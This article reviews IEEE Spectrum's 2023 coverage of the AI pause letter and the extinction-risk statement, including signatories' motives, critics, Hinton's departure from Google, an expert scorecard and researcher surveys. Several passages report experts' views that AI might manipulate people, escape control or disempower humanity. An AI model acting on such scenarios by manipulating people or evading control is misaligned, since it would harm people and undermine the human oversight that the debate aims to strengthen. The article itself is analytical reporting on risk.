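# IEEE Spectrum's coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

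## The two statements and what IEEE Spectrum published about them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), an open letter asking artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), a single sentence on the danger that AI could cause human extinction. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, covered the dispute over AI's dangers from April to December. Its coverage consisted of a report on IEEE members who had signed the pause letter, a scorecard of 22 experts' views, interviews with two researchers, and a year-end list of the AI articles on which readers had spent the most time.

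The coverage is interesting mainly because many of the magazine's readers build AI systems or the hardware they run on. A subscription comes with IEEE membership, and the members are engineers and scientists in electrical and computer fields. Some members also signed the appeals. At least seven people on the pause letter's list of prominent signatories are listed as IEEE Fellows, the association's highest grade of membership, including Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, and Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Richard Tong, who chairs IEEE's committee on AI standards, and Nell Watson of the IEEE Standards Association signed the extinction statement.

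Editors writing for such readers had less need than newspaper editors to explain the technology, and more reason to expect an argument. Their framing (the sources, wording, comparisons and format they chose to show readers what the dispute was about) therefore deserves a close look, and it can only be judged against the text of the two documents.

### IEEE, Spectrum and The Institute

IEEE describes itself as the world's largest technical professional organisation. It has over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, more than two-thirds of whom live outside the United States. It runs conferences, publishes research journals and writes technical standards, the best known of which are Ethernet and Wi-Fi.

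*Spectrum* is IEEE's general magazine. It first appeared in January 1964, a year after two older American engineering societies merged to form IEEE. Journalists and subject experts write it, and IEEE distinguishes the magazine's explanatory articles from the peer-reviewed papers in its journals.

*The Institute* publishes news about IEEE and its members. Early issues of *Spectrum* mixed technology journalism with reports on the association's elections and governance. Donald Christiansen, who became *Spectrum*'s editor in 1972, thought one magazine should not try to do both. According to IEEE's *The Institute*, a short history of the publication, the IEEE board came to agree after several years, and *The Institute* appeared as a four-page insert in December 1976 and as a separate issue in August 1977. It is now a section of *Spectrum*'s website. A report on why members signed a petition belongs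 in *The Institute*, while a scorecard of famous researchers is ordinary *Spectrum* journalism. Readers who arrive from a search engine may not notice the difference, since both appear on the same website.

Neither publication represents the association's position on AI. In January 2022, IEEE Spectrum's *About Us* page stated that authors were responsible for their own articles and that articles "do not represent official positions of IEEE". The members who signed the pause letter also did so as individuals.

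### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. Its letter is dated 22 March 2023 but was not widely published until a week later, probably because of an embargo. Kahn (2023) reported on it in *Fortune* on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), dated 31 March, the organisers complained that somebody had shared the embargoed text on social media too early, and that people had maliciously added false names before the planned release. They said they had since improved their checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

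The institute's staff wrote the text. They consulted the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw the letter when asked to sign it. The organisers conceded that not all signatories agreed with every word, so a signature is rather weak evidence of what a given person feared.

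The timing followed from GPT-4, which the company OpenAI had released earlier in March. GPT-4 is a large language model: an AI system trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The letter opens with the claim that such systems are becoming competitive with human beings at general tasks, and that laboratories are racing to build stronger ones which nobody, their makers included, can understand or reliably control. It then puts four dangers to the reader as questions:

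- machines flooding information channels with propaganda and falsehood;
- the automation of all jobs, including fulfilling ones;
- nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber, outsmart and replace people;
- the loss of control over civilisation.

Propaganda and job losses were already familiar worries about the software of 2023, while the other two dangers depend on much more capable systems. The letter cites work on both kinds of danger, including research on the social harms of language models, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a paper by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

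The more distant dangers stem from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the flexible, wide-ranging intellect of a human being. Definitions of AGI vary. In the FAQ, the organisers described systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", whereas IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse: A Scorecard* (2023) defined AGI by "a flexible human-level intellect". An AI system as able as an ordinary person would meet *Spectrum*'s definition but fall well short of the organisers'. Two experts who disagree about how near AGI is may therefore disagree partly about what the term means.

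The letter calls on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The protocols should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very demanding for software that, according to the letter, its makers do not understand.

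For the longer term, the signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. They also wanted researchers to shift their efforts to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and "aligned", meaning that the systems' goals match what people intend.

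The letter says that its request "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. In the FAQ, the organisers added that they were not seeking a ban on AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market, and that the request applied only to the few companies able to train such systems. They did not regard present harms such as discrimination and misinformation as a distraction from AGI, and wanted work on both. Answering the objection that other countries would use the pause to catch up, they argued that six months was too short for that. They cited as a precedent the moratorium on certain genetic experiments that preceded the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on rules for continuing.

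The letter gives no way to measure whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4. When asked about this, the organisers suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, with the pause applying above some threshold, but they did not propose a number. They also admitted that the wider reforms would take far longer than six months, and hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. By that reasoning, the letter could achieve part of its purpose even if no laboratory paused.

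### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that funds and conducts research on large-scale risks from AI and campaigns about them. Its statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Extinction is a narrower subject than existential risk, which also includes catastrophes that leave survivors but no prospect of recovery.

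A preamble explains why the statement is so short. The organisers wrote that experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing many risks from AI, but that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. They meant the short statement to overcome that obstacle, open up discussion, and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. The technical sense of that phrase fits their purpose. A researcher may privately worry about extinction and suspect that colleagues do too, but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. With a public list, each of them can see that the others worry, and that the others can see it too.

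The extinction-risk statement depended on the prominence of its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners and by the organisers' count the two most cited computer scientists, head the list. The chief executives of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer and another Turing Award winner, along with philosophers, lawyers, climate scientists and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted the conspicuous absence of Meta's leadership. The release gives no total number of signatures, but it explains that staff verified each signatory by email or personal contact, a prudent step after false names had appeared on the pause letter.

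The organisers went further in the press release than the signatories had in the statement. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement ranks the *effort* to reduce the risk alongside the effort on nuclear war. Someone could accept that while thinking extinction from AI quite unlikely, if they believed that even a small chance of losing everyone deserved such effort. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also called for guardrails, new institutions and global action, and said that AI needed the same level of effort as the world had given to nuclear risk. The signatories had not endorsed any of these proposals by signing the statement.

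### A demand and a ranking

The pause letter demands action and specifies who should stop, what they should stop doing and for how long, and who should compel them if they refuse. The extinction statement ranks a risk but proposes no remedy, deadline or responsible party. Readers could judge whether the pause letter had succeeded by whether laboratories stopped their training runs, but no comparable event could show that the extinction statement had failed.

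Support for one statement does not imply support for the other. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran companies that a pause would have bound, all signed the extinction statement, but none is among the prominent signatories in the pause letter's PDF. The pause letter does not contain the word "extinction", and a person could sign it out of concern about propaganda or employment without having an opinion about extinction. Many people signed both, including Bengio, Russell, Barto and Max Tegmark, the physicist who was president of the Future of Life Institute.

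"The experts are worried" is therefore a poor summary of either list. A journalist has to establish which danger a signatory had in mind, how likely they thought it was, and whether they wanted anyone to stop work because of it. *Spectrum* covered these questions in articles of different formats, with varying success.

### The articles in order

- **April 2023:** "'AI Pause' Open Letter Stokes Fear and Controversy", a report on IEEE members who had signed the pause letter and their reasons.
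- **May 2023:** "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already", Glenn Zorpette's interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which a blog excerpted as *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023).
- **June 2023:** "The AI Apocalypse: A Scorecard", in which IEEE Spectrum sorted the views of 22 experts into yes, no or maybe.
- **By 5 September 2023:** "OpenAI's Moonshot: Solving the AI Alignment Problem", an interview with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI.
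- **27 December 2023:** the year's top ten AI articles, which a blog reposted in January as *IEEE "Spectrum's Top AI Stories of 2023"* (2024).

The Leike interview was online by 5 September, when Abulafia (2023) linked to it in *OpenAI's Moonshot*, and it may have appeared some days earlier. The Brooks interview was online by 21 May, when Mendes (2023) linked to it in *Interesting read*. That was nine days before the extinction statement, so Brooks's advice to calm down cannot have been a reply to Hinton, Altman and the other signatories, although someone reading the articles together could easily take it for one.

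None of the five articles is solely about the extinction statement. A few weeks after the statement's release, *Spectrum*'s editors mentioned it alongside the pause letter in one paragraph of the scorecard's introduction.

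## What IEEE members and critics said about the pause letter

Margo Anderson's article "'AI Pause' Open Letter Stokes Fear and Controversy" appeared in *The Institute* in April 2023. Anderson contacted IEEE members who had signed the letter, and the article gives six people's reasons for signing, which had little in common. Only one of the six was mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and two had reservations about the letter itself.

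### Six members and their reasons

Duncan Steel, a professor at the University of Michigan, wanted independent standards for AI. Stephen Deiss, a retired engineer, objected that nobody was regulating the technology. The letter addressed both concerns by proposing outside audits and new regulators. But neither remedy requires a pause, since a government can set up a regulator while companies continue training models.

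Eleanor (Nell) Watson, an AI ethicist, saw voice-cloning software as a threat to social trust. People routinely identify relatives and colleagues on the phone by voice alone, and cloning makes that unsafe. Watson welcomed the debate but doubted that a moratorium would work, because unscrupulous developers would be the least likely to obey it.

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worried about uses and misuses that nobody had yet discovered, though he would have worded the letter differently. He explained his reasons more fully in an NPR interview the day the letter came out, transcribed in Northern Public Radio's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development* (2023). He compared the pace of AI to a jump from the Model T straight to a national highway system with cars doing 80 miles an hour, leaving no time to work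 out the rules. He thought a pause would let academics explain to the public what the models could not do, since people readily overestimate them. He did not expect the companies to stop, but he hoped the letter would make the public more aware of the issue.

Jorge Higuera feared superintelligent AI in the wrong hands, which is different from the letter's "loss of control of our civilization". Alignment could succeed in making a superintelligent system do exactly what its owner wanted, and the result would still be what Higuera feared if the owner were a criminal or a dictator.

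Grady Booch, the IBM software engineer, said he signed the pause letter because of bias, misinformation and the secrecy of AI companies. He cited Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on those problems, although she had publicly rejected the letter.

### Gebru, Yudkowsky and Chollet

Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, thought the letter's focus on distant dangers drew attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing. She also had a personal reason to respond, because the first work in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models that she wrote with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

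The four replied within days in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They attributed AI's harms to the people and corporations that deploy it, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. But they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, according to the extracts in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, including watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021.

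The four objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do and deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind it. Worrying about what such a being might do next may distract people from what the company that owns the software is doing now. The four wanted people to look at the companies, which in their view were centralising power and increasing inequality. Bender added that exaggerated claims about AI help its makers sell it, even when they are warnings, as Meyer (2023) reported for *Fortune* in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*.

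In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, defended the footnote by arguing that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence with the citation, not the whole letter. This rule is reasonable, but it does not help him here, because the footnote supports the letter's opening sentence, on the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and the four authors specifically rejected that phrase.

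Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for some twenty years, thought that the letter asked for far too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March, he praised the signatories and called a six-month moratorium better than none, but he had refused to sign. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Researchers do not know at what point an AI system becomes dangerously capable, so a laboratory could pass that point without noticing.
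- Nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings. One that did not care would use the world's resources, people included, for other purposes.
- Researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.
- Making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, half as long as the field of AI has existed.

By Yudkowsky's estimate, the letter asked for about one-sixtieth of the time needed. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. Governments would track the specialised chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In an addendum two days later, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and said he had meant that countries should accept some risk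 of nuclear retaliation when they enforced the ban. Most of these proposals follow from his premise, which many signatories did not accept, that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would almost certainly kill everyone.

François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, complained that people were overreacting to large language models in both directions. If people cannot yet tell what these systems can do, then both the enthusiasts and the alarmed are basing policy on impressions. Stone, who signed the letter, had said something similar about the public's inflated expectations. He concluded that researchers needed time to correct them, but someone who shared Chollet's view could reasonably conclude that the letter was making them worse.

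### Present harms and future ones

A six-month pause on successors to GPT-4 would have left existing models on the market and done nothing about the harm they were already causing, which weakens the case for a pause as a response to present harms. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pressed this point in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were real risks, but thought the letter had misdescribed them. Their own examples, as Meyer summarised them, were careless users spreading falsehoods, companies exploiting artists' work without payment, and security failures such as leaks of personal data.

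The organisers denied that anyone had to choose between present and distant risks. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that it had supported the European Union's AI Act, action by American regulators against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. That record answers the charge of indifference but does not quite answer Gebru's argument about attention. Legislators and journalists have limited attention, and extinction makes a better headline than the pay of people who label data. Whether worry about distant risks crowds out work on present ones is an empirical question, and in the spring of 2023 both sides were largely guessing at the answer.

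Stone's reasoning is a better way to connect present harms to a pause. Researchers were still discovering what existing models could be used for while the next generation was in development, so the number of unexamined uses kept growing. A pause would have given researchers and regulators a chance to catch up, though it would not have repaired harm already done. The argument works only if they would have used the time well.

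The two camps also overlapped more than their public quarrel suggested. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor emeritus, signed although he disagreed with those who feared that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control. He worried more about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists, according to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). Booch belongs in the same group. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whom the letter cited, objected to the use of her work. Yet her paper had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen them. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described a division among AI's critics as well as between critics and enthusiasts,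 which fits the evidence better than a contest between two sides.

### Developers who would ignore a pause

Watson's doubt about unscrupulous developers, in various forms, was probably the most common practical objection to the letter. The investor Daniel Petre told an Australian newspaper that China and Russia would carry on even if the American companies stopped. Tim Hwang, chief executive of the data company FiscalNote, thought the signatories had valid concerns but that telling an industry to stop making money was impractical. Stone conceded that the companies had no incentive to comply apart from their employees' consciences.

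The organisers replied that few developers were capable of such training and that six months was too short for others to catch up. This is a fairly good defence of the pause itself. A fraudster or a small, careless company could not have trained such a system, so their refusal to pause would have changed nothing. But the reply does not address Watson's own example, because fraudsters can clone voices with existing tools.

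The Future of Life Institute believed that the leaders of the large companies would privately like a pause but felt that they had to keep up with their competitors. On this view, each company would stop if a public, verifiable commitment assured it that the others had stopped too. But a company can hardly check that its rivals are obeying a limit that nobody has set, and Mitchell complained to Reuters about the lack of one.

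The letter proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and called the idea terrible for that reason. He thought officials who halted a technology they did not understand would damage competition and set a bad precedent. Yudkowsky also believed that a real halt would require state power, and wanted governments to use a great deal of it. The two men disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and therefore about what sacrifices were justified. The letter was vague about those sacrifices, which may have helped it attract signatures from people who would have disagreed about them.

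### How the article described the letter

Anderson reported that opinion among IEEE members was diverse. The six reasons support this, but they came from members chosen because they had signed the letter, so the sample excluded any engineer who thought it foolish. The article's outright critics (Gebru, Yudkowsky and Chollet) all came from the wider debate, so a reader might think that IEEE engineers differed only over why to support a pause. The members who declined to sign might have had the most interesting technical objections.

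The article's least accurate claim is that the letter demanded a "cessation of research". The letter asked only for a temporary halt to the largest training runs. The difference matters to engineers, many of whom do AI research that the pause would not have affected, and to the people Anderson quoted. Stone had told Northern Public Radio's listeners that he "would not at all be in favor of stopping research on artificial intelligence". Other outlets made the same mistake, but a specialist magazine had less excuse than a news agency such as Reuters, which described the letter as demanding a pause in research.

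Anderson also compared the pause letter with the Future of Life Institute's earlier campaign against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. He dated that campaign's letter to 2016, but it came out in 2015. Tegmark (2015) announced it in *Open letter on AI weapons*, a post dated 29 July 2015, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) says it was released on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires.

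The slip is small, but the comparison has other problems. The two campaigns share an organiser, a method and some signatories, including Stuart Russell, but their demands differ. The weapons letter called for a ban on one military use of AI, regardless of model size, while the pause letter called for a delay in building large models for any purpose. *Spectrum* had also published an article in the earlier debate. According to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, Evan Ackerman wrote in *Spectrum* in 2015 that nobody could stop armed robots from arriving, and that the better question was whether they might fight with fewer casualties than human soldiers. Readers who remembered his article would already have known an argument against such campaigns.

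Anderson's article also argues that sensationalism is a poor way to address real problems, and Gebru and her co-authors would have agreed. But this is an odd point to make under a headline about fear and controversy, and most of the members' reasons were sober ones about standards, regulation, fraud and secrecy.

### What other signatories told two MIT students

Six people are too few to show why thousands signed. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), interviewed a larger group in April and May 2023 for *Why They're Worried*. Their findings suggest that Anderson's six were fairly typical of the early expert signatories. The students emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, along with nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 people, and others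 answered written questionnaires. Participants read and approved how the students represented them.

This was coursework without peer review, and the authors admitted that their sample was small and biased. People who agree to discuss a letter may have unusual views about it. Still, the respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. Andrew Barto and another IEEE Fellow, Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, took part.

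Almost none of these signatories had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They signed to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave cautious companies some cover. James Koppel, a programming researcher, took existential risk far more seriously than most and argued that a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

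The worries that Struckman and Kupiec recorded closely match those in Anderson's article. Respondents talked about persuasive falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, companies becoming too powerful, and systems whose workings nobody could inspect. Most mentioned jobs, which none of the six people in Anderson's article gave as a main reason. A few raised the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content, which is close to Gebru's concern with exploitative labour.

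Several respondents also argued for caution on the ordinary professional rule that engineers test a product before they release it, which requires no opinion about superintelligence. Barto remarked that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not simply build it and let the public try it out. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, asked people to imagine the railways adopting the software industry's motto about moving fast and breaking things. Yudkowsky had also used a bridge as a comparison, claiming that holding AGI research to the same rigour would shut it down overnight. Winfield and Barto drew the milder conclusion that AI should be regulated, and Barto insisted that regulation should not inhibit research.

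### After the letter

No pause followed in 2023. The day after the letter's release, Meyer noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. In May, Google announced that it was training its next large model, Gemini, which it released in December. The campaign did have some political effect. In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president Marc Rotenberg had signed it, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to act faster on its own AI ethics principles. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed a little but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

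In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a larger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The proposal has no six-month limit and no comparison with a particular model. Because the prohibition would end only when its conditions are met, it is much closer to the indefinite halt Yudkowsky wanted in 2023, though the statement contains none of his enforcement measures.

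## Geoffrey Hinton, the extinction statement and the scorecard of 22 experts

Geoffrey Hinton still worked for Google when the pause letter came out, and he did not sign it. His departure became public at the start of May 2023, and four weeks later he was the first signatory listed on the extinction statement. Hinton had spent his career developing neural networks, the technology underlying GPT-4, and newspapers called him the "godfather of AI". His warning was therefore harder for engineers to dismiss than a campaigner's.

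### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton called his reasons for leaving Google "complicated" in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*. At 75, he was finding it hard to remember the details that technical work requires. He also wanted to praise Google's conduct so far, and thought the praise would be more credible once he had left. He believed that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say.

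Early reports simplified Hinton's departure from Google. The *New York Times* broke the story, and Hinton complained on Twitter the same day that it implied he had left to criticise Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he had left so that he could discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had "acted very responsibly". The *Times* also reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, but he told The Spectator that he didn't really have regrets, because the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote when he chose the work.

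Hinton told a conference at MIT on 3 May that he had changed his mind about how well the machines could reason (Fortune, 2023). He had come to think that digital intelligence might have an advantage over biological intelligence, a view that the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute also publicised. The advantage is that identical copies of a neural network can run on many computers, learn from different data, and then pool what they have learned by exchanging the numerical strengths of their connections. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, mostly in words, because no two brains have the same wiring.

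Hinton also worried that AI systems could manipulate people. He said at the conference that systems that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would know how to influence people, and that even without direct control of anything "they can certainly get us to pull levers". This is a reply to the common objection that software without a body can do little harm. Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton.

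Hinton had no remedy to offer and was not sure one existed. According to MIT Sloan, he thought competition between companies under capitalism, or between countries such as the United States and China, made further development inevitable. He saw some hope in rivals' shared interest in preventing an AI takeover, which would be bad for everyone. These views made the extinction statement easier for him to sign than the pause letter, because he could call the risk a global priority without demanding a halt that he thought would not happen.

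According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, the debate centered on whether the main dangers of AI lie in the present or the future. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" and formerly led Google's AI ethics team, objected that Hinton was passing over present harms to worry about more distant ones. Gebru had made a similar complaint about the pause letter. The complaint has more force against Hinton, who had overseen Google's research team in Toronto for ten years and was now vouching for the company's conduct. He did talk about "bad actors" using AI for bad things, but Mitchell and her co-authors were mostly concerned with what respectable companies were doing.

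A search found no separate *Spectrum* report on Hinton's 2023 resignation. The scorecard was the magazine's main article on what prominent researchers believed. Its introduction names four experts, and Hinton is not among them.

### How the scorecard worked

Eliza Strickland's "The AI Apocalypse: A Scorecard" appeared in June 2023. It opens by asking whether GPT-4 is a major step towards AGI, and whether an AGI might be so unlike humans that it would see no point in keeping them around. The editors warned readers not to expect anything close to a consensus.

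Spectrum's editors chose 22 "AI luminaries" and searched news articles, social media feeds and books for their public statements. They then used their "best judgment" to summarise each person's beliefs about large language models, the likelihood of AGI and the risk of "civilizational havoc", and to assign positions of yes, no or maybe. The article describes no interviews or questionnaires. Experts who thought the editors had got them wrong could write in, and the editors promised to fix the entry. Readers could also nominate missing experts.

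The offer of corrections was fair, but it relied on the experts to notice the article and care enough to complain. Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students who interviewed signatories of the pause letter that spring, had asked their participants to approve the descriptions before publication. Asking 22 experts to do the same would have been quite practical.

IEEE Spectrum contrasted opinions on whether AGI was near and whether it would be catastrophic. Eliezer Yudkowsky took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the world was no closer to it than 30 years earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued long before GPT-4 that an AGI far more capable than people would probably escape the digital world and destroy civilisation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected such scenarios. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton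 and Bengio, and the three men, who are most often credited with modern neural networks, disagreed about whether their work might lead to human extinction.

The scorecard's best feature was that it separated the two questions. A person can believe that AGI is near and harmless, or that it is remote but would be lethal, and a single scale from optimism to pessimism would confuse these positions. The distinction mattered, since eight of the 22 experts (36%) believed that large language models could lead to AGI but only four (18%) believed that AGI could lead to catastrophe, according to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*.

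### What a yes, no or maybe can hide

These percentages describe only the 22 people the editors picked, and each expert counts for about 4.5 percentage points. If the editors had replaced two of the unalarmed experts with two of Yudkowsky's allies, the share expecting catastrophe would have risen from 18% to 27%. The selection also favoured people with something quotable to say, and it excluded anyone who had never spoken publicly about the end of civilisation, probably including most researchers.

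The three categories are also very broad. When an interviewer guessed that the chance of AI catastrophe was more than 10% and less than 90%, Jan Leike, the OpenAI alignment researcher whom *Spectrum* interviewed later that summer, replied that he would probably give the same range. The exchange appears in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such estimates. "Maybe" would be a reasonable label for Leike's answer, but it would also fit an estimate of 2%, and people with such different estimates might want very different policies.

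Even one person's answer depends on the outcome in question. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models with human feedback, gave a 20% probability in 2023 that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave 46% to the broader possibility that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by then. An editor sorting Christiano's views on "civilizational havoc" would have to decide which figure to use and whether either was high enough to count as a yes.

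The word "could" causes a similar problem. According to The Decoder's summary, the four experts believed that AGI *could* lead to doomsday. Taken literally, that would include anyone who puts the chance at 5%, so the other 18 must all think doomsday is impossible or have no settled view. The editors more likely reserved "yes" for people who considered disaster fairly probable, but readers can't tell from the totals where the threshold was.

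People who comment publicly are also not all answering the same question. One person writes a book about superintelligence and another makes a joke on Twitter, each to a different audience and with a different definition of AGI. Signatures are no easier to interpret, because they can suggest more alarm than the signer feels. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the extinction statement and then wrote two days after its release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), that he should learn not to sign group statements. He did worry about catastrophe, mainly because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and one flaw can compromise every machine of the same type. But he expected people to see new security risks coming long before really dangerous machines arrived.

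### What larger groups of researchers answered

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking everyone the same question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large survey with a full published method. The team, at University College London, collected the names of people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random selection of 99,516 of them. The survey was open for about a month in the summer of 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4.3% of the people invited.

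O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, less than hype. Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, which many people would regard as part of the same problem. Even together, the two categories make up a small minority.

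This doesn't necessarily contradict the magazine's use of "apocalypse" in its headline, because a person's greatest worry is different from their estimate of a risk. Someone can put the chance of a house fire at 1% a year, buy insurance and smoke alarms, and still worry most about the mortgage.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023, four months after the scorecard. They invited around 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. They asked one group of respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some respondents gave very high figures.

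A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening specifically because people could not control advanced AI. This event is narrower, so it cannot be more probable, yet the median estimate was 10%, twice the first group's. Both groups were random subsets of the same pool, so the difference probably comes mostly from the wording. If wording can have this much effect in a careful survey with precise questions, editors interpreting scattered remarks are unlikely to be consistent.

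Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues objected that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replied that the invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and had not mentioned risk. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried people being more likely to take part. It does not show that 5% is a sound estimate, and Grace and colleagues cautioned that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting.

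Selection can have a large effect when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the first question before the event, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. The altered wording and the passage of more than two years may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening on existential risk are not typical, and people who become famous for their opinions about it may not be typical either.

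In *Spectrum*'s table, 18% of the experts feared catastrophe, while about 3% of respondents in the worldwide survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their main worry. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things, but a journalist who quoted only one could make the profession look calm or terrified.

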